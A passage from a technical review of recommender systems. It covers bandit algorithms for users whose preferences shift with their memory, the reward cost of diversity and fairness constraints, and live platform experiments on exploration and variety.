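Agarwal and Brown note that researchers widely assume both recency bias and that people like things more as they see them more. The band allows mild boredom, but not a user whose interest in a video drops from 1 to 0.2 as its share of memory rises. In the comics experiment described earlier, less frequent readers rated every series higher when they read the series in rotation, so the assumption that liking grows with exposure may hold for only some users.

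### When only the last few choices matter

Periodic measurements fail when the memory horizon stays constant while T grows, because the memory changes too much during each measurement. For scale-bounded preferences, Agarwal and Brown's algorithm instead treats each item as one arm of an ordinary bandit, without measuring scores. To pull an arm, the recommender keeps that item on every menu for a long block of rounds and fills the other places with the items that have the smallest shares of memory. As the item becomes familiar, its share of choices rises towards the level that the smoothed simplex allows. Exp3 then uses the block's average reward to pick the item for the next block.

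To keep each average within α of its long-run value, the proof uses blocks of about m/α⁴ rounds. For a constant m, Exp3's regret over the blocks is then about √T/α², and the errors add αT. Setting α = T^(−1/6) makes both terms T^(5/6). With this α, γ = 0.99 and a billion rounds, there are only ten blocks, each lasting about 100 million rounds, or 2,700 years at 100 choices a day. The distribution of rewards may change at most once in that time.

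Blocks may not need to be this long, since the example user needed only about three memory horizons to reach 90%. The batching argument of Arora and colleagues, which gives T^(2/3) regret when the environment has limited memory, might also apply here.

The result also requires λ ≥ σ²k/n and a larger φ, 3λk³σ⁶. With menus of two, 1,000 items, σ = 1 and the smallest permitted λ, φ is 0.048, and one item can receive 95% of choices under the benchmark. With menus of five, again with σ = 1 and the smallest permitted λ, φ is below 1 only if the catalogue has more than 1,875 items.

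Without the scale-bounded condition, even the always-realizable set can be unattainable. Agarwal and Brown prove this with a user for whom γ is below 1/2, so that the latest choice outweighs all earlier ones together. The memory vector then encodes the exact order of recent choices, and preferences can depend on that order. With γ = 1/4 and 1,000 items, roughly the last five choices have a noticeable effect, so there are about 10^15 possible recent histories. For n items, the number is about n^(log n).

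In this construction, menus contain half the catalogue and only item 1 ever gives a reward. Item 1 always has a low score. For each recent history, a different random set of 498 other items has the same low score, and the remaining items score 1. The best menu contains item 1, those 498 items and any one other. The user then picks item 1 with probability 1/1,000, compared with at most 1/1,500 from any other menu. The current history will almost never have occurred before, so the recommender has no way to identify which 498 items to show. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to T until T reaches roughly n^(log n).

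The loss is small in absolute terms, at most about 0.0003 per round in this example. The user is also smooth only in a technical sense, because the smoothness constant L has to grow with n. Histories that differ only in the oldest of those five choices have memory vectors about 1/n apart but unrelated scores. A user with L = 1 couldn't have so many unrelated preferences.

### Short memory with a simple structure

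Short memory is much less of an obstacle if one simple rule determines how every history affects reward. In a linear bandit with memory, the reward depends on the current action's features and on d unknown numbers that describe the user's tastes. The last m actions strengthen or weaken those tastes in a way the recommender knows. A recommender that always takes the action that looks best now can still have linear regret, even if it knows the tastes exactly, because its choices may weaken the user's taste for what they like.

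*Generalized Linear Bandits with Memory* (Ann, Choi and colleagues, 2026) improves the known regret bound for this problem from T^(3/4) to √T without changing the algorithm. The algorithm commits to a block of actions before observing their results. The paper analyzes each block as a single decision, whereas the earlier analysis treated the actions as separate decisions. It also introduces a new algorithm that extends the √T rate to rewards such as clicks.

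Liu and Jia (2026), in *Bellman-Centric Learning*, then showed that memory adds only a fixed amount of lost reward, apart from logarithmic factors. Their algorithm makes a new plan only when its data have grown substantially. A new plan may start with an unfavourable memory, but any two memories become identical after the same m actions, so each change of plan loses at most about m rounds of reward. With d = 10, m = 100, a million rounds and all other scales set to 1, the loss from memory is about 1,000 and the loss from ordinary learning is about 10,000. In the bound of Ann and colleagues, the memory term alone is about 32,000. Liu and Jia also proved a matching lower bound.

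These results don't contradict the n^(log n) barrier, since d numbers now determine the effect of every history. They also apply to a recommender that chooses the user's next item directly, without a menu. Regret doesn't include computing time, and in the general case planning still requires searching through sequences of m actions. The number of such sequences grows exponentially with m.

### Recommendation as a control problem

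Engineers who design autopilots or thermostats choose inputs to guide the state of a system. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, apply this view to recommendation but note that designers have not traditionally built recommenders this way. Brown and colleagues had used it in 2024 to bring the two benchmarks above under one theory. The state is the user's memory vector, the action is a mix of menus, and the memory moves by

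v ← (1 − θ)v + θp,

where p is the distribution of choices that the mix produces and θ plays the role of 1 − γ. It may vary from round to round as long as it stays above some minimum.

The central condition in Brown and colleagues' work is local controllability. In its weak form, the recommender must be able to move the state, in one round, to any point within ρ times the state's distance from the edge of the benchmark set. If the state is 0.1 from the edge and ρ is 0.01, the recommender must be able to reach every point within 0.001 of the state. In the strong form, the reachable distance is the same everywhere, including at the edge. Under either form, the recommender can hold the state still. They show that some such condition is essentially necessary by proving that regret is linear if every action moves the state by at least a fixed distance whenever it is near the best state.

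Once the condition holds, a standard optimiser can choose each new memory vector, taking steps small enough that the vector is always attainable, and the recommender calculates the menus that produce it. The optimiser therefore doesn't need a model of the user.

With known scores and full feedback, regret is of order √(Tm) against the always-realizable set. For a horizon of m = 100 and T = one million rounds, that is about 10,000, or 0.01 per round. This average keeps falling as T grows, whereas the two long-horizon bounds for unknown preferences level off when the horizon is fixed. Against the smoothed simplex, the bound has an extra factor of 1/√(λφ), which is about 35 for the user with λ = 0.01 and φ = 0.08. This raises the average to about 0.35 per round, because the guaranteed steps are so small.

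This version updates the memory using the expected distribution p, although a real user picks one item at a time. The theory allows disturbances, but in the weak form each must be smaller than roughly ρ times the distance to the edge. For the always-realizable set, ρ equals θ, and a single random choice typically moves the memory by more than this limit. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover a user who makes random choices, though the fluctuations partly cancel out and should do less harm than deliberate interference.

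*Steady-state Based Approach to Online Non-stochastic Control* (Hebbar, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2026) also compares an algorithm with the best state it could hold steady, and obtains √T regret for known linear systems with full feedback. It enlarges the benchmark by letting the controller respond to the current state, since some states can be held steady only with continual correction.

The table below compares the assumptions and regret rates, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An algorithm with a worse rate can still earn more reward if its benchmark is harder to match, so √T regret against the always-realizable set isn't necessarily better than T^(3/4) regret against the smoothed simplex.

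| Result | Assumptions | Benchmark | Feedback | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Brown, 2022 | Equal weights; locally learnable scores; λ ≥ k²/n | Varied distributions in the always-realizable set | Bandit | T^(3/4) |
| Agarwal and Brown, 2023 | Horizon T^c; smooth scores; λ ≥ k/n | Always-realizable set | Bandit | T^(1−c/4) |
| Agarwal and Brown, 2023 | Horizon T^c with c < 1; smooth, scale-bounded scores | Smoothed simplex | Bandit | T^(1−c/2) + T^(1/2+c/2) |
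| Agarwal and Brown, 2023 | Constant horizon; scale-bounded scores; λ ≥ σ²k/n; rewards that rarely change | Smoothed simplex | Bandit | T^(5/6) |
| Agarwal and Brown, 2023 | γ < 1/2; smooth scores only | Always-realizable set | Bandit | Linear until T is about n^(log n) |
| Brown and colleagues | Known scores; λ > (k − 1)/(n − 1); no random choices | Always-realizable set | Full | √(Tm) |
| Brown and colleagues | Known scale-bounded scores; no random choices | Smoothed simplex | Full | √(Tm/(λφ)) |
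| Brown and colleagues | Any known, locally controllable system | Best fixed state | Bandit | T^(3/4) |
| Brown and colleagues | Unknown, locally controllable system; nearly linear effects of actions; a known action that holds the state nearly still | Best fixed state | Full | √T |
| Liu and Jia | Last m actions matter in a known way; linear rewards; no menus | Best sequence of actions | Bandit | dm + d√T |

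## What does enforced variety cost in reward?

A recommender can have no regret against the best varied distribution and still earn much less than it would without a diversity rule. Compared with the best unrestricted distribution, it loses

T × (cost of the constraint per round) + (regret against the best varied distribution).

A better learning algorithm can reduce only the second term. The first term grows in proportion to T even if every reward is known in advance.

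### A loss in every round

The lost reward is easiest to calculate if the user's preferences are fixed and the recommender chooses each item directly, without a menu. Suppose four items have average rewards of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and a rule requires each to be chosen in at least 10% of rounds. The recommender does best by choosing the first item in 70% of rounds and the others in 10% each, which earns 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 per round. Without the rule it could earn 0.6, so the rule reduces reward by 0.06 per round, or 6,000 over 100,000 rounds.

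When every item has the same floor, the reward lost per round is the floor times the sum of the items' gaps to the best one, here 0.1 × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.06. Doubling the floor doubles the loss. In a large catalogue, even a small floor can lose a lot of reward. If 99 items are each worse than the best by 0.2, a floor of 0.5% per item takes up 49.5% of the rounds and loses about 0.1 per round.

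### The cheapest way to meet an entropy floor

An entropy floor leaves the recommender free to decide which items supply the variety. It has to maximise Σ_i p_i r_i, where r_i is item i's average reward, while keeping the entropy H(p) at or above c. The standard method gives entropy a price θ and maximises

Σ_i p_i r_i + θH(p).

A little more share for item i changes this total at the rate r_i − θ(log p_i + 1). At the best distribution the rate must be the same for all items, since otherwise the recommender could gain by moving some share from one item to another. So log p_i equals r_i/θ plus a constant, and

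p_i = exp(r_i/θ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/θ).

This is the softmax formula. A small θ concentrates the choices on the best item and a large θ spreads them out, so the recommender picks the θ that makes the entropy equal c.

With rewards of (1, 0, 0, 0) and an entropy floor of about 1.003, the policy meets the floor exactly at θ ≈ 0.56, where exp(1/θ) = 6. Item 1 then gets 6/9 of the rounds and each of the others gets 1/9. The average reward is 2/3 per round, which is 1/3 less than without the floor. The next table shows the reduction for other floors with the same rewards.

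| Required entropy, as a share of the maximum | Item 1's share | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 81% | 0.19 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.35 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 25% | 0.75 |

Raising the entropy floor from zero to a quarter of its maximum lowers reward by 0.07 per round, and raising it over the last tenth lowers reward by 0.25. θ is the slope of the curve of lost reward against the entropy floor. At a floor of 1.003, raising the floor by another 0.01 would lower reward by about 0.0056 per round.

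An entropy floor reduces reward only a little if the catalogue has a good second choice. With rewards of (1, 0.9, 0, 0) and the same floor of 1.003, the best distribution gives about 50% to the first item, 40% to the second and 5% to each of the others, which lowers expected reward by 0.14. A rule that gave every item at least 1/9 would lower it by 0.23 here, although with rewards of (1, 0, 0, 0) the two rules lower it by the same amount.

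An entropy floor reduces reward only if it requires more variety than the menus already force. In the earlier example with four videos and menus of two, video 1 could get at most 2/3 of the choices at first, whatever the recommender did. If only video 1 gives a reward, the recommender should put it on every menu. Rotating the other three videos through the second slot then produces the distribution with entropy 1.003, and no other choice of menus would give more reward.

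### Limits on groups of content

Celis and colleagues studied rules that set a lower and an upper limit on the total probability of recommending items from each group, such as left-leaning and right-leaning news. The distributions that satisfy all the limits form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners, and the one with the highest expected reward is at a corner. When the groups don't overlap, a recommender that knows the rewards can find this corner greedily, by giving the best item as much probability as the limits allow, then the second-best item, and so on.

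Their limits hold in every round, whereas Agarwal and Brown's entropy floor applies to the user's whole history. This affects how much reward is lost when rewards change over time. Suppose item 1 gives a reward of 1 only in the first half of the rounds, and item 2 gives a reward of 1 only in the second half. Requiring each item to get half of all choices by the end doesn't reduce the total reward, but applying the same requirement in every round halves it.

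Celis and colleagues adapted two bandit algorithms to these limits. L1-OFUL keeps a region of plausible values for all the items' rewards and picks the allowed distribution with the highest reward under the most favorable of those values. The original algorithm, OFUL, uses a region with a curved boundary, which makes this step NP-hard. L1-OFUL uses a region with 2n corners instead, so it solves 2n linear programs per round. Constrained ε-greedy is simpler and solves one linear program per round. It usually follows the allowed distribution with the highest estimated reward, but with a shrinking probability it draws from a fixed varied distribution.

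The regret of both algorithms depends on Δ, the difference in reward between the best corner and the second-best. Ignoring constants, the bound is (n/Δ)(log² T + n log T + n² log log T) for L1-OFUL and log T/(ηΔ²) for constrained ε-greedy, where η is the distance between the fixed varied distribution and the nearest limit. In the example with 10% floors, Δ is 0.12, and an even split has η = 0.15. With the exploration schedule in the theorem, constrained ε-greedy would explore in about 9,200 of 100,000 rounds. This exploration would reduce total reward by about 830, compared with 6,000 for the constraint itself.

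Celis and colleagues first simulated two groups of four items. The best item in the user's preferred group had an average reward of 0.82, and the best in the other group had 0.72. Reserving a share ℓ of recommendations for the less preferred group therefore lowers the reward by about ℓ/10 per round, and both algorithms came close to that figure after 1,000 rounds. An even split would lower the reward by 0.05, or 6%. The loss is small because the simulation gave the less preferred group an item nearly as good.

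Their second test used four weeks of reading records from 21 people, with 81 articles a day in seven categories such as science, politics and sports. Celis and colleagues assumed, as a worst case, that a reader gets no reward from a category they never read. They limited how far the share of any category could differ between two readers. Capping the difference at 75 percentage points reduced revenue by about 5%, and the loss rose to about 10% as the cap approached 50 points. (These figures seem to come from the news data, since the same limits would reduce revenue by about a third as much in the simulated example.) Under the tightest limits, the algorithms earned little more than random selection that obeyed them. Even without limits, L1-OFUL had to learn the articles' rewards, and its normalised reward was about 0.05 below that of a recommender that already knew them.

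Celis and colleagues also found that upper limits reduced reward less than lower limits that guaranteed the same maximum difference between readers. Suppose a reader gets a reward of 1 from science, 0.9 from business and nothing from the other five categories. An upper limit of 6/7 on every category ensures that a category's share differs by at most 86 percentage points between any two readers. The recommender can give the remaining 1/7 to business, which lowers the average reward by 0.014. A lower limit of 1/49 on every category gives the same guarantee, but the recommender must then show all five unwanted categories, which lowers the average reward by 0.104.

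A badly chosen limit can eliminate almost all of the reward. If only one group contains anything the user wants and the rule caps that group at 1% of recommendations, the recommender loses 99% of the reward. *Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (Kapoor, Keswani and colleagues, 2018) describes a prototype news search that let readers set the limits with sliders. By default, at least 20% of articles came from liberal outlets and at least 20% from conservative ones. A reader who never clicks on one side's articles would click about a fifth less often under this default. Kapoor and colleagues consider the choice of limits an important open problem, because asking users may not always be feasible or desirable.

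### Who pays for variety

An average loss in reward can hide large differences between users. In *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2023) first considered a rule that no user's mix of content may differ too much from the average mix. They proved that the best policy under this rule can place the whole loss on the minority.

Suppose 80 of 100 users want only category 1 and the other 20 want only category 2. Each wanted item earns a reward of 1 and each unwanted item earns 0. If no user's share of a category may differ from the average by more than 48 percentage points, the best policy shows the majority only category 1, while 40% of what it shows the minority is unwanted. This reduces the platform's total reward by 8 per round, all of it from the minority.

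Borgs and colleagues therefore proposed another rule. Every user must see each category at least κ times as often as the average user does, where κ is between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.25, the majority gets 5% unwanted content and the minority 20%. The platform again loses 8 per round, but now 4 comes from each group. A minority user still loses four times as much as a majority user, because the minority has fewer users to share its half of the loss. The rule also spares users any category that interests no one. Using real preference data, Borgs and colleagues calculated the best policies under their rules and found only a minor loss of utility.

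### Required variety as exploration

A recommender has to show poor items occasionally to learn that they are poor, and a diversity rule can already require this. In *Diversity-Preserving k-Armed Bandits, Revisited*, Hadiji, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2024) used this idea to build an algorithm that calculates an upper confidence bound for each item, as UCB does, and then picks the allowed distribution with the highest average bound. They proved that if the best allowed distribution gives every item a positive share, regret against it stays below a constant, however large T becomes.

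With a floor of 10%, each item has been shown at least about t/10 times by round t. The chance of misjudging which item is best then falls exponentially with t, so the sum of these chances over all rounds is finite. In the four-item example with the standard UCB bonus, after 1,500 rounds an item at its floor has a bonus of about 0.31, and an item with 70% of the showings has a bonus of about 0.12. The difference is smaller than the 0.2 gap in their rewards, so from then on the algorithm always chooses the right distribution, apart from noise in the estimates. Before then, it can lose at most 0.12 × 1,500 = 180 in reward, because no allowed distribution is more than 0.12 per round worse than the best.

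Some rules don't supply this exploration. Suppose the rule only caps each item at 70% and the rewards are 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The best distribution gives 70% to the first item, 30% to the second and nothing to the last two, so the recommender has to explore those two deliberately. Hadiji and colleagues proved that regret then grows as log T, at least if there is no known ceiling on how good an item could be. An entropy floor has a softmax solution that gives every item some share, but its boundary is curved, so small errors in the estimated rewards keep shifting the chosen distribution slightly. The loss is proportional to the squared error, which shrinks as 1/t, so regret should again grow as about log T.

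A similar effect appears when variety is part of the goal. In *Mixture-Greedy for Online Generative Model Selection*, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2026) studied a bandit that samples from several generative models and seeks the mixture that scores best on measures that reward diverse output. The best mixture usually includes several models, so a greedy algorithm, which always picks the mixture with the best estimated score, keeps sampling all of them. In their experiments, adding a UCB bonus consistently slowed learning. They also proved sublinear regret for the greedy method under certain conditions on the measure. Rewarding only clicks does not keep a greedy recommender exploring in this way, because the best single item then scores at least as well as any mixture.

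Without a floor, ordinary UCB would show each of the three worse items about 500 times in 100,000 rounds and have a regret of about 300. The floor requires 10,000 showings of each, twenty times as many. The exploration it forces saves at most a few hundred in regret but causes 6,000.

Learning may need variety only at the start. In *Recycling History*, Sankagiri, Etesami and colleagues (2025) modelled a recommender that has the user compare each new item with one they consumed earlier. To learn the user's tastes, it needs a past item that differs from the new one in whichever feature is still uncertain, such as length or genre. The history must therefore be "rich", meaning varied enough to allow a useful comparison on any feature or combination of features. Sankagiri and colleagues proved that a short phase of random recommendations creates such a history with high probability. The length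 of this phase is proportional to the number of features, apart from logarithmic factors.

After that phase, their algorithm always recommends the item that looks best. It explores only by choosing which older item to compare it with, which loses no reward because the user has already consumed the older item. The regret grows as √T. In simulations, the method had significantly lower regret than a leading algorithm that compares two new items at a time. If random recommendations lose 0.15 per round, as an even mix does in the four-item example, a phase of 200 rounds would lose 30. The model assumes fixed tastes. If tastes change, old comparisons go out of date and the recommender may need to vary its recommendations again.

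### Do variety and low regret support each other?

Agarwal and Brown wrote in 2022 that their results suggest "a synergy between the goal of regret minimization and showing diverse content". One argument for this is that varied consumption avoids histories that are hard to reverse. If advertisers stop paying for the only kind of content a user has come to like, a recommender that kept the user's history varied can switch to other content more easily.

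Variety therefore protects against a change in rewards, and whether that protection is worth the lost reward depends on the risk. In the four-item example, suppose the first item's reward might fall to zero halfway through 100,000 rounds. Suppose also that, after the fall, a user who has seen only that item would still choose it half the time, while a user with a varied history would follow any allowed distribution.

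| | Item 1 keeps its reward | Item 1's reward falls to zero halfway |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity rule | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Floor of 10% for each item | 54,000 | 45,000 |

The rule has the higher expected reward only if the probability of the fall is above 6/11, or about 55%. The threshold would be lower for a user who was harder to win back. Agarwal and Brown require their regret guarantees to hold for any sequence of rewards. This amounts to treating the worst case as certain, which always makes protecting against it look worthwhile.

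The other argument for enforced variety is free exploration, meaning that the required variety already makes the recommender try different items. The evidence for this comes from Hadiji and colleagues, who assume that tastes are fixed and that the recommender chooses items directly. Agarwal and Brown's algorithm doesn't use free exploration, since it explores through a separate learning stage and random perturbations. Its regret bound grows as T^(3/4) whether the entropy floor is low or high.

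The argument against the synergy is that a diversity rule reduces regret partly by lowering the benchmark. The following table shows results for the four-item example with different floors over 100,000 rounds.

| Floor for each item | Best allowed reward per round | Cost of the constraint | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 12,000 | 4,000 |
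| 25% | 0.45 | 15,000 | 0 |

With four items, a floor of 25% per item allows only an even split. A recommender that learns nothing then has zero regret relative to the best allowed policy, but its total reward is 15,000 lower than if it always showed the best item.

Borgs and colleagues found the same pattern in their model. As their rule gets stricter, the reward of the best allowed policy falls faster than the learner's ability to match it. With m users and two categories, regret grows as m√T if κ is below 1/2, but only as √(mT), apart from logarithmic factors, if κ = 1 and everyone must see the same mix. For 100 users and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that reduces regret from 10,000 to 1,000. But in the example with a majority of 80 users, showing everyone the same mix lowers reward by at least 20 per round, or 200,000 in total.

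Restricting the recommender to varied distributions can make low regret achievable when it is impossible against more ambitious benchmarks. But the restriction doesn't necessarily raise total reward, and it can't if preferences are fixed. Low regret also doesn't always require a strict diversity rule. In 2023, Agarwal and Brown achieved sublinear regret against nearly all distributions, including very concentrated ones, for users who forget old choices and whose liking grows roughly in line with familiarity.

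### When users want variety

The calculations so far treat each item's reward as independent of what else the user sees. If users like variety for its own sake, some of it can increase reward. Ann, Hwang and Oh (2026), in *Diversified Multinomial Logit Contextual Bandits*, built this into a model of menus from which the user may choose nothing. The probability of a click on item i from menu S is

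exp(u_i) / [exp(−w·D(S)) + Σ_j exp(u_j)],

where u_i is the item's relevance to the user, D(S) measures how varied the menu is, w is the weight of variety, and the sum runs over the items on the menu. A more varied menu shrinks the first term in the denominator, which represents leaving without a choice.

Suppose a menu of two similar comedies has relevance values of 0 and 0 and a variety score of 0. The user clicks on one of them with probability 2/3. Replacing one comedy with a documentary of relevance −0.2 raises the variety score to 1. If w = 0.5, the probability of a click rises to 75%. The replacement makes a click more likely if w is above about 0.1.

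The algorithm learns w and the relevance values from users' choices. Finding the best menu would require checking every combination, so the algorithm adds items one at a time, choosing whichever most increases the estimated chance of a click. This guarantees about 73% of the best menu's reward when the values are known, and regret is measured against that 73%. The model assumes that w is positive and that all clicks are worth the same, so the algorithm can estimate how much variety helps but can't detect that variety puts a user off. Ann and colleagues note that encouraging variety may conflict with maximising reward if some items earn more than others. Varied menus don't guarantee varied consumption either, because a user could pick the comedy every time.

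Users probably differ in how much variety they want. *Adaptive Quality-Diversity Trade-offs for Large-Scale Batch Recommendation* (Réda, Rigaux and colleagues, 2026) adapts the balance between relevance and variety to each user. The method represents items as arrows in a space of features and measures the variety of a batch by the volume that its arrows span. Two arrows of length 1 at right angles span an area of 1, while two that are 10 degrees apart span only 0.17. A weight between 0 and 1 determines how much relevance counts compared with this volume. After each batch, an online learning algorithm updates the weight from the user's feedback, so that variety increases if the user responds well to it and decreases if not. The method can also filter out items that are too similar to those in the user's history, since the volume measures variety only within a single batch.

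Réda and colleagues had no live users to test, so their feedback came from models of users' responses. Real feedback might also mislead the algorithm if the benefits of variety take time to appear. A user who tires of comedies only after the fiftieth might respond well to batches with little variety until then, and the algorithm would keep reducing variety. This kind of tuning looks for the amount of variety that yields the most reward. A platform that wants more variety than that still needs a fixed limit and has to accept lower reward.

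## Does variety reduce use on real platforms?

If rewards are fixed, every recommendation of a less rewarding item permanently lowers the platform's total reward. In live trials, exploration has usually reduced use only slightly in the short run, and in two large trials use rose. But not all of these trials made consumption more varied, and none required a minimum entropy for a user's whole history.

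### Small losses in ordinary tests

*Online Matching* (2023) describes live exploration of roughly 10 million newly uploaded videos. The researchers divided the videos into ten groups and tested one group on 6% of user traffic, where engagement fell by 0.05%. The loss was much larger in a related test that limited the exploration to 2% of traffic.

A loss in engagement may be small because there was little exploration. With fixed rewards, the loss is the share of recommendations used for exploration multiplied by the drop in engagement on those recommendations. Exploring in 0.1% of recommendations, each half as engaging as usual, would also reduce engagement by 0.05%, so the trial is compatible with the theoretical loss.

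Platforms can also explore where it affects use least. *Where to Explore* (Chen and Hegde, 2025) describes a streaming service with over 100 million monthly users that puts exploratory content in a separate row, far enough down the page that people already engage less there. *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (2025) reports a live experiment in which a new system made more items available for recommendation while showing exploratory items fewer times, and users were more satisfied with the items it explored.

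The benefits of exploration are harder to measure than the engagement lost to it. Bi, Chi and colleagues (2023), at Google, note that ordinary randomised tests of exploration often find a neutral or negative effect on engagement. Suppose the recommender discovers a good new video by showing it to the treatment group. It can then recommend the video to the control group too. Both groups benefit from the discovery, but only the treatment group loses engagement to exploration, so a comparison of the groups shows mostly the loss.

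Researchers can avoid this by dividing the items as well as the users, so that each group benefits only from its own discoveries. This design measures how much exploration enlarges the usable catalogue, but not whether a larger catalogue keeps people on the platform. Bi and colleagues tested that link by removing content in a four-week experiment and concluded that exploration has long-term value. Their test may overstate that value, because removing videos people already watch could do more harm than adding unknown ones does good.

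### Equally varied recommendations, different results

*Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of adding variety on a Google platform with billions of users. One added α times the entropy of the recommender's choice probabilities to its objective, so α played the same role as the weight on entropy in the previous section. The other counted an item's reward four times, but only if the user enjoyed the item and hadn't engaged with its topic in the past week.

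The first three columns of figures below come from offline tests. Topic diversity is the chance that two recommended items belong to different topics. The surprise score is the share of recommendations that users enjoyed and that came from topics new to them.

| Method | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Surprise score | Enjoyment in live tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recommender | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 | Baseline |
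| Entropy bonus, α = 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.817 | 0.038 | No significant gain |
| Entropy bonus, α = 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.861 | 0.033 | Slightly worse |
| Bonus for relevant surprises | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.044 | Significant gain |

The stronger entropy bonus and the surprise bonus produced almost the same topic diversity, but only the surprise bonus increased enjoyment. Accuracy can't explain the whole difference, because the weaker entropy bonus gave about the same accuracy as the surprise bonus but no significant benefit. Chen and colleagues suggest that people value new topics when the recommendations are also relevant to them. Enjoyment didn't change when the researchers rewarded items from unfamiliar content providers instead of unfamiliar topics.

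The benefit of the surprise bonus grew over the six-week trial, and users came back on more days. This is the best evidence among these trials that a platform can add variety without losing use, at least over six weeks. However, a separate system mixed these recommendations with others before users saw them, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if the whole feed became this varied.

### A sleep reminder that increased use

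*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign that was supposed to reduce use. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, a Chinese short-video platform promoted clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised these clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until the user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

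During the campaign, the treated group spent 2.18% more time in the app than the control group overall, and 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. Only 18.5% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The estimated effect on people who received a reminder because of the boost is therefore larger, at 13.5% more time overall and 93% more at night. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign, then the difference disappeared. Night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

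The recommendations also changed during those eight weeks. Games made up about 4.07% of the videos in treated users' feeds, compared with 3.92% in the control group's, a relative increase of 3.9%. The share of anime rose by 2.5% and that of celebrity entertainment by 0.6%, while books fell by 2.4% and cars by 1.8%. Treated users also watched a larger proportion of the videos the platform recommended.

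The researchers attribute this to forced exploration. They argue that the algorithm had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content, so it rarely showed them any and had little chance to correct the mistake. The boost produced new evidence of their interest, and the algorithm adjusted its recommendations. Viewing of live streams, which the boost did not directly affect, stayed the same. This is some evidence that users did not become more enthusiastic about the platform in general.

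The experiment provides strong evidence that the boost increased use, but the explanation is less certain because the researchers inferred the algorithm's learning from its later recommendations. Games gained much more than celebrity entertainment, although the supposed error was in the algorithm's estimate of interest in celebrities. If the platform recommends more games late at night, the feed could also have changed because people stayed up later. The researchers expected the largest changes among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

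The average feed didn't become more varied. According to the published category shares, only about 0.4% of recommendations moved between categories, and the entropy of the average mix fell by less than 0.001. Individual feeds may have changed more. Exploration can therefore increase use without a lasting increase in variety, because a recommender can try something new, learn that people like it, and then show them more of it.

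### Do people with varied tastes stay longer?

The most striking figures on retention are correlational. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) studied the listening of over 100 million users, with about 70 billion plays in four weeks of July 2019, in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*. They represented songs as vectors, which point in similar directions when the songs often appear in the same playlists, and measured how close each user's songs were to that user's average. Unlike entropy, this measure accounts for how similar the songs are.

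Among users who played similar numbers of songs, those with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave Spotify and up to 35 points more likely to become paying subscribers. But keen music fans may both explore more and stay longer. A family sharing one account would also appear to have varied tastes and might be slow to cancel.

Anderson and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on how to rank recommendations, but it did not test whether variety keeps people subscribed. Ranking by relevance worked well for everyone and mattered much more to users with narrow tastes.

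Later work has not settled whether getting people to listen more widely makes them stay longer. Two studies of music listening examined variety but did not test this effect. Hansen, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting Consumption towards Diverse Content on Music Streaming Platforms*, found that their models improved user satisfaction but reduced diversity. *Follow the guides* (2021), an observational study of about 9,000 music listeners over a year, found that the relationship between recommendations and variety depends on the user.

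### What a short test can miss

A small gain in retention can outweigh a loss of daily use. Suppose a diversity rule reduces use by 1% but lowers the share of subscribers who leave each month from 5% to 4.9%. The average subscription then lasts 20.4 months instead of 20, so total use per subscriber rises by about 1%. A test that measured one month's use would show only the loss. The platform would need about 740,000 subscribers in each test group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in departures in one month.

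*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) reports a live test at Spotify in which short-term and long-term results differed. The test changed how the app ranked a shelf of podcasts new to the user. It scored each podcast by multiplying the chance that the user would try it by the number of days they would then be expected to listen over 60 days. A podcast that 10% of users try and then play on three days scores 0.3, while one that 8% try and then play on five days scores 0.4.

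The control version estimated repeat listening only from people who had discovered a podcast at least 60 days earlier, so it had little data on new releases. The new version also used data from the first days or weeks of listening. In a two-month test involving hundreds of millions of users, it increased 60-day listening time per recommendation by over 10%, although people tried slightly fewer podcasts. For recent releases, listening time rose by over 50%.

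These figures count only listening that began with a recommendation on the shelf, so they don't show that people used Spotify more overall. The new version also didn't explore deliberately, and the number of recommendations for recent releases hardly changed. The trial is good evidence that the number of podcasts people try is a poor measure of long-term success, but weak evidence about whether variety increases long-term use.

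A platform could choose how much variety to show based on its long-term effects. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025) proposes learning rankings from plentiful data such as clicks, and using scarcer data on weekly return visits or subscription renewals to choose broader settings, such as how strongly to favour diversity. In the paper's numerical example, 49 of the 50 parameters are learned from clicks, which reduces the long-term data needed by about 98%.

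### Can a platform explore too much?

The stronger entropy bonus at Google gave slightly worse live results, which suggests that a platform can add too much variety. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (*Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, 2026) looked for the point where more exploration stops benefiting a user. They analysed existing film ratings from 6,040 MovieLens users and listening histories from 1,000 Last.fm users rather than running a live trial.

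They ran four standard recommenders on these records, grouped the recommendation lists by how varied they were, and measured the hit rate, which is how often a list included the item the user chose next. On Last.fm, one recommender's hit rate fell steadily as variety increased, while another's rose at first and then levelled off. On MovieLens, hit rates changed less with variety. Users with short histories seemed to reach saturation sooner.

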